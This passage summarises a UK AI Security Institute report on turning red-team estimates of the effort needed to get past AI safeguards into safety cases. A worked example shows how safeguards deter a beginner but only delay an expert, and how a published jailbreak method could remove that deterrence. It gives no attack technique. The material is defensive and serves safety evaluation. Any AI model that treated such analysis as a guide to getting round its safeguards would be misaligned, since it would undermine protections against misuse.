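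The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* shows in more detail how a developer could use such a description, through an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example, a red team estimates how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then enters this estimate, along with evidence about the system's dangerous capabilities and the likely threat actors, into a model of how much that effort would deter real misuse.

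How well safeguards work depends on the actor. Suppose, for example, that they raise the time needed to get each useful answer from ten minutes to ten hours. A beginner who needs 30 answers would then have to spend 300 hours instead of five, while an expert who needs only three would spend 30 hours instead of half an hour. If both give up after 100 hours, the safeguards stop the beginner but only delay the expert. A red team would report ten hours per answer in both cases.

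The institute also expects the estimate to change after release, as more people try to get round the safeguards and find new ways to do it. It suggests that developers monitor the risk continuously, for example by paying people who report jailbreaks, and respond when it becomes unacceptable. In the invented example, a published method that cut the time to one hour per answer would reduce the beginner's total to 30 hours. The safeguards would then stop neither person, although the model and both people's skills would be unchanged.
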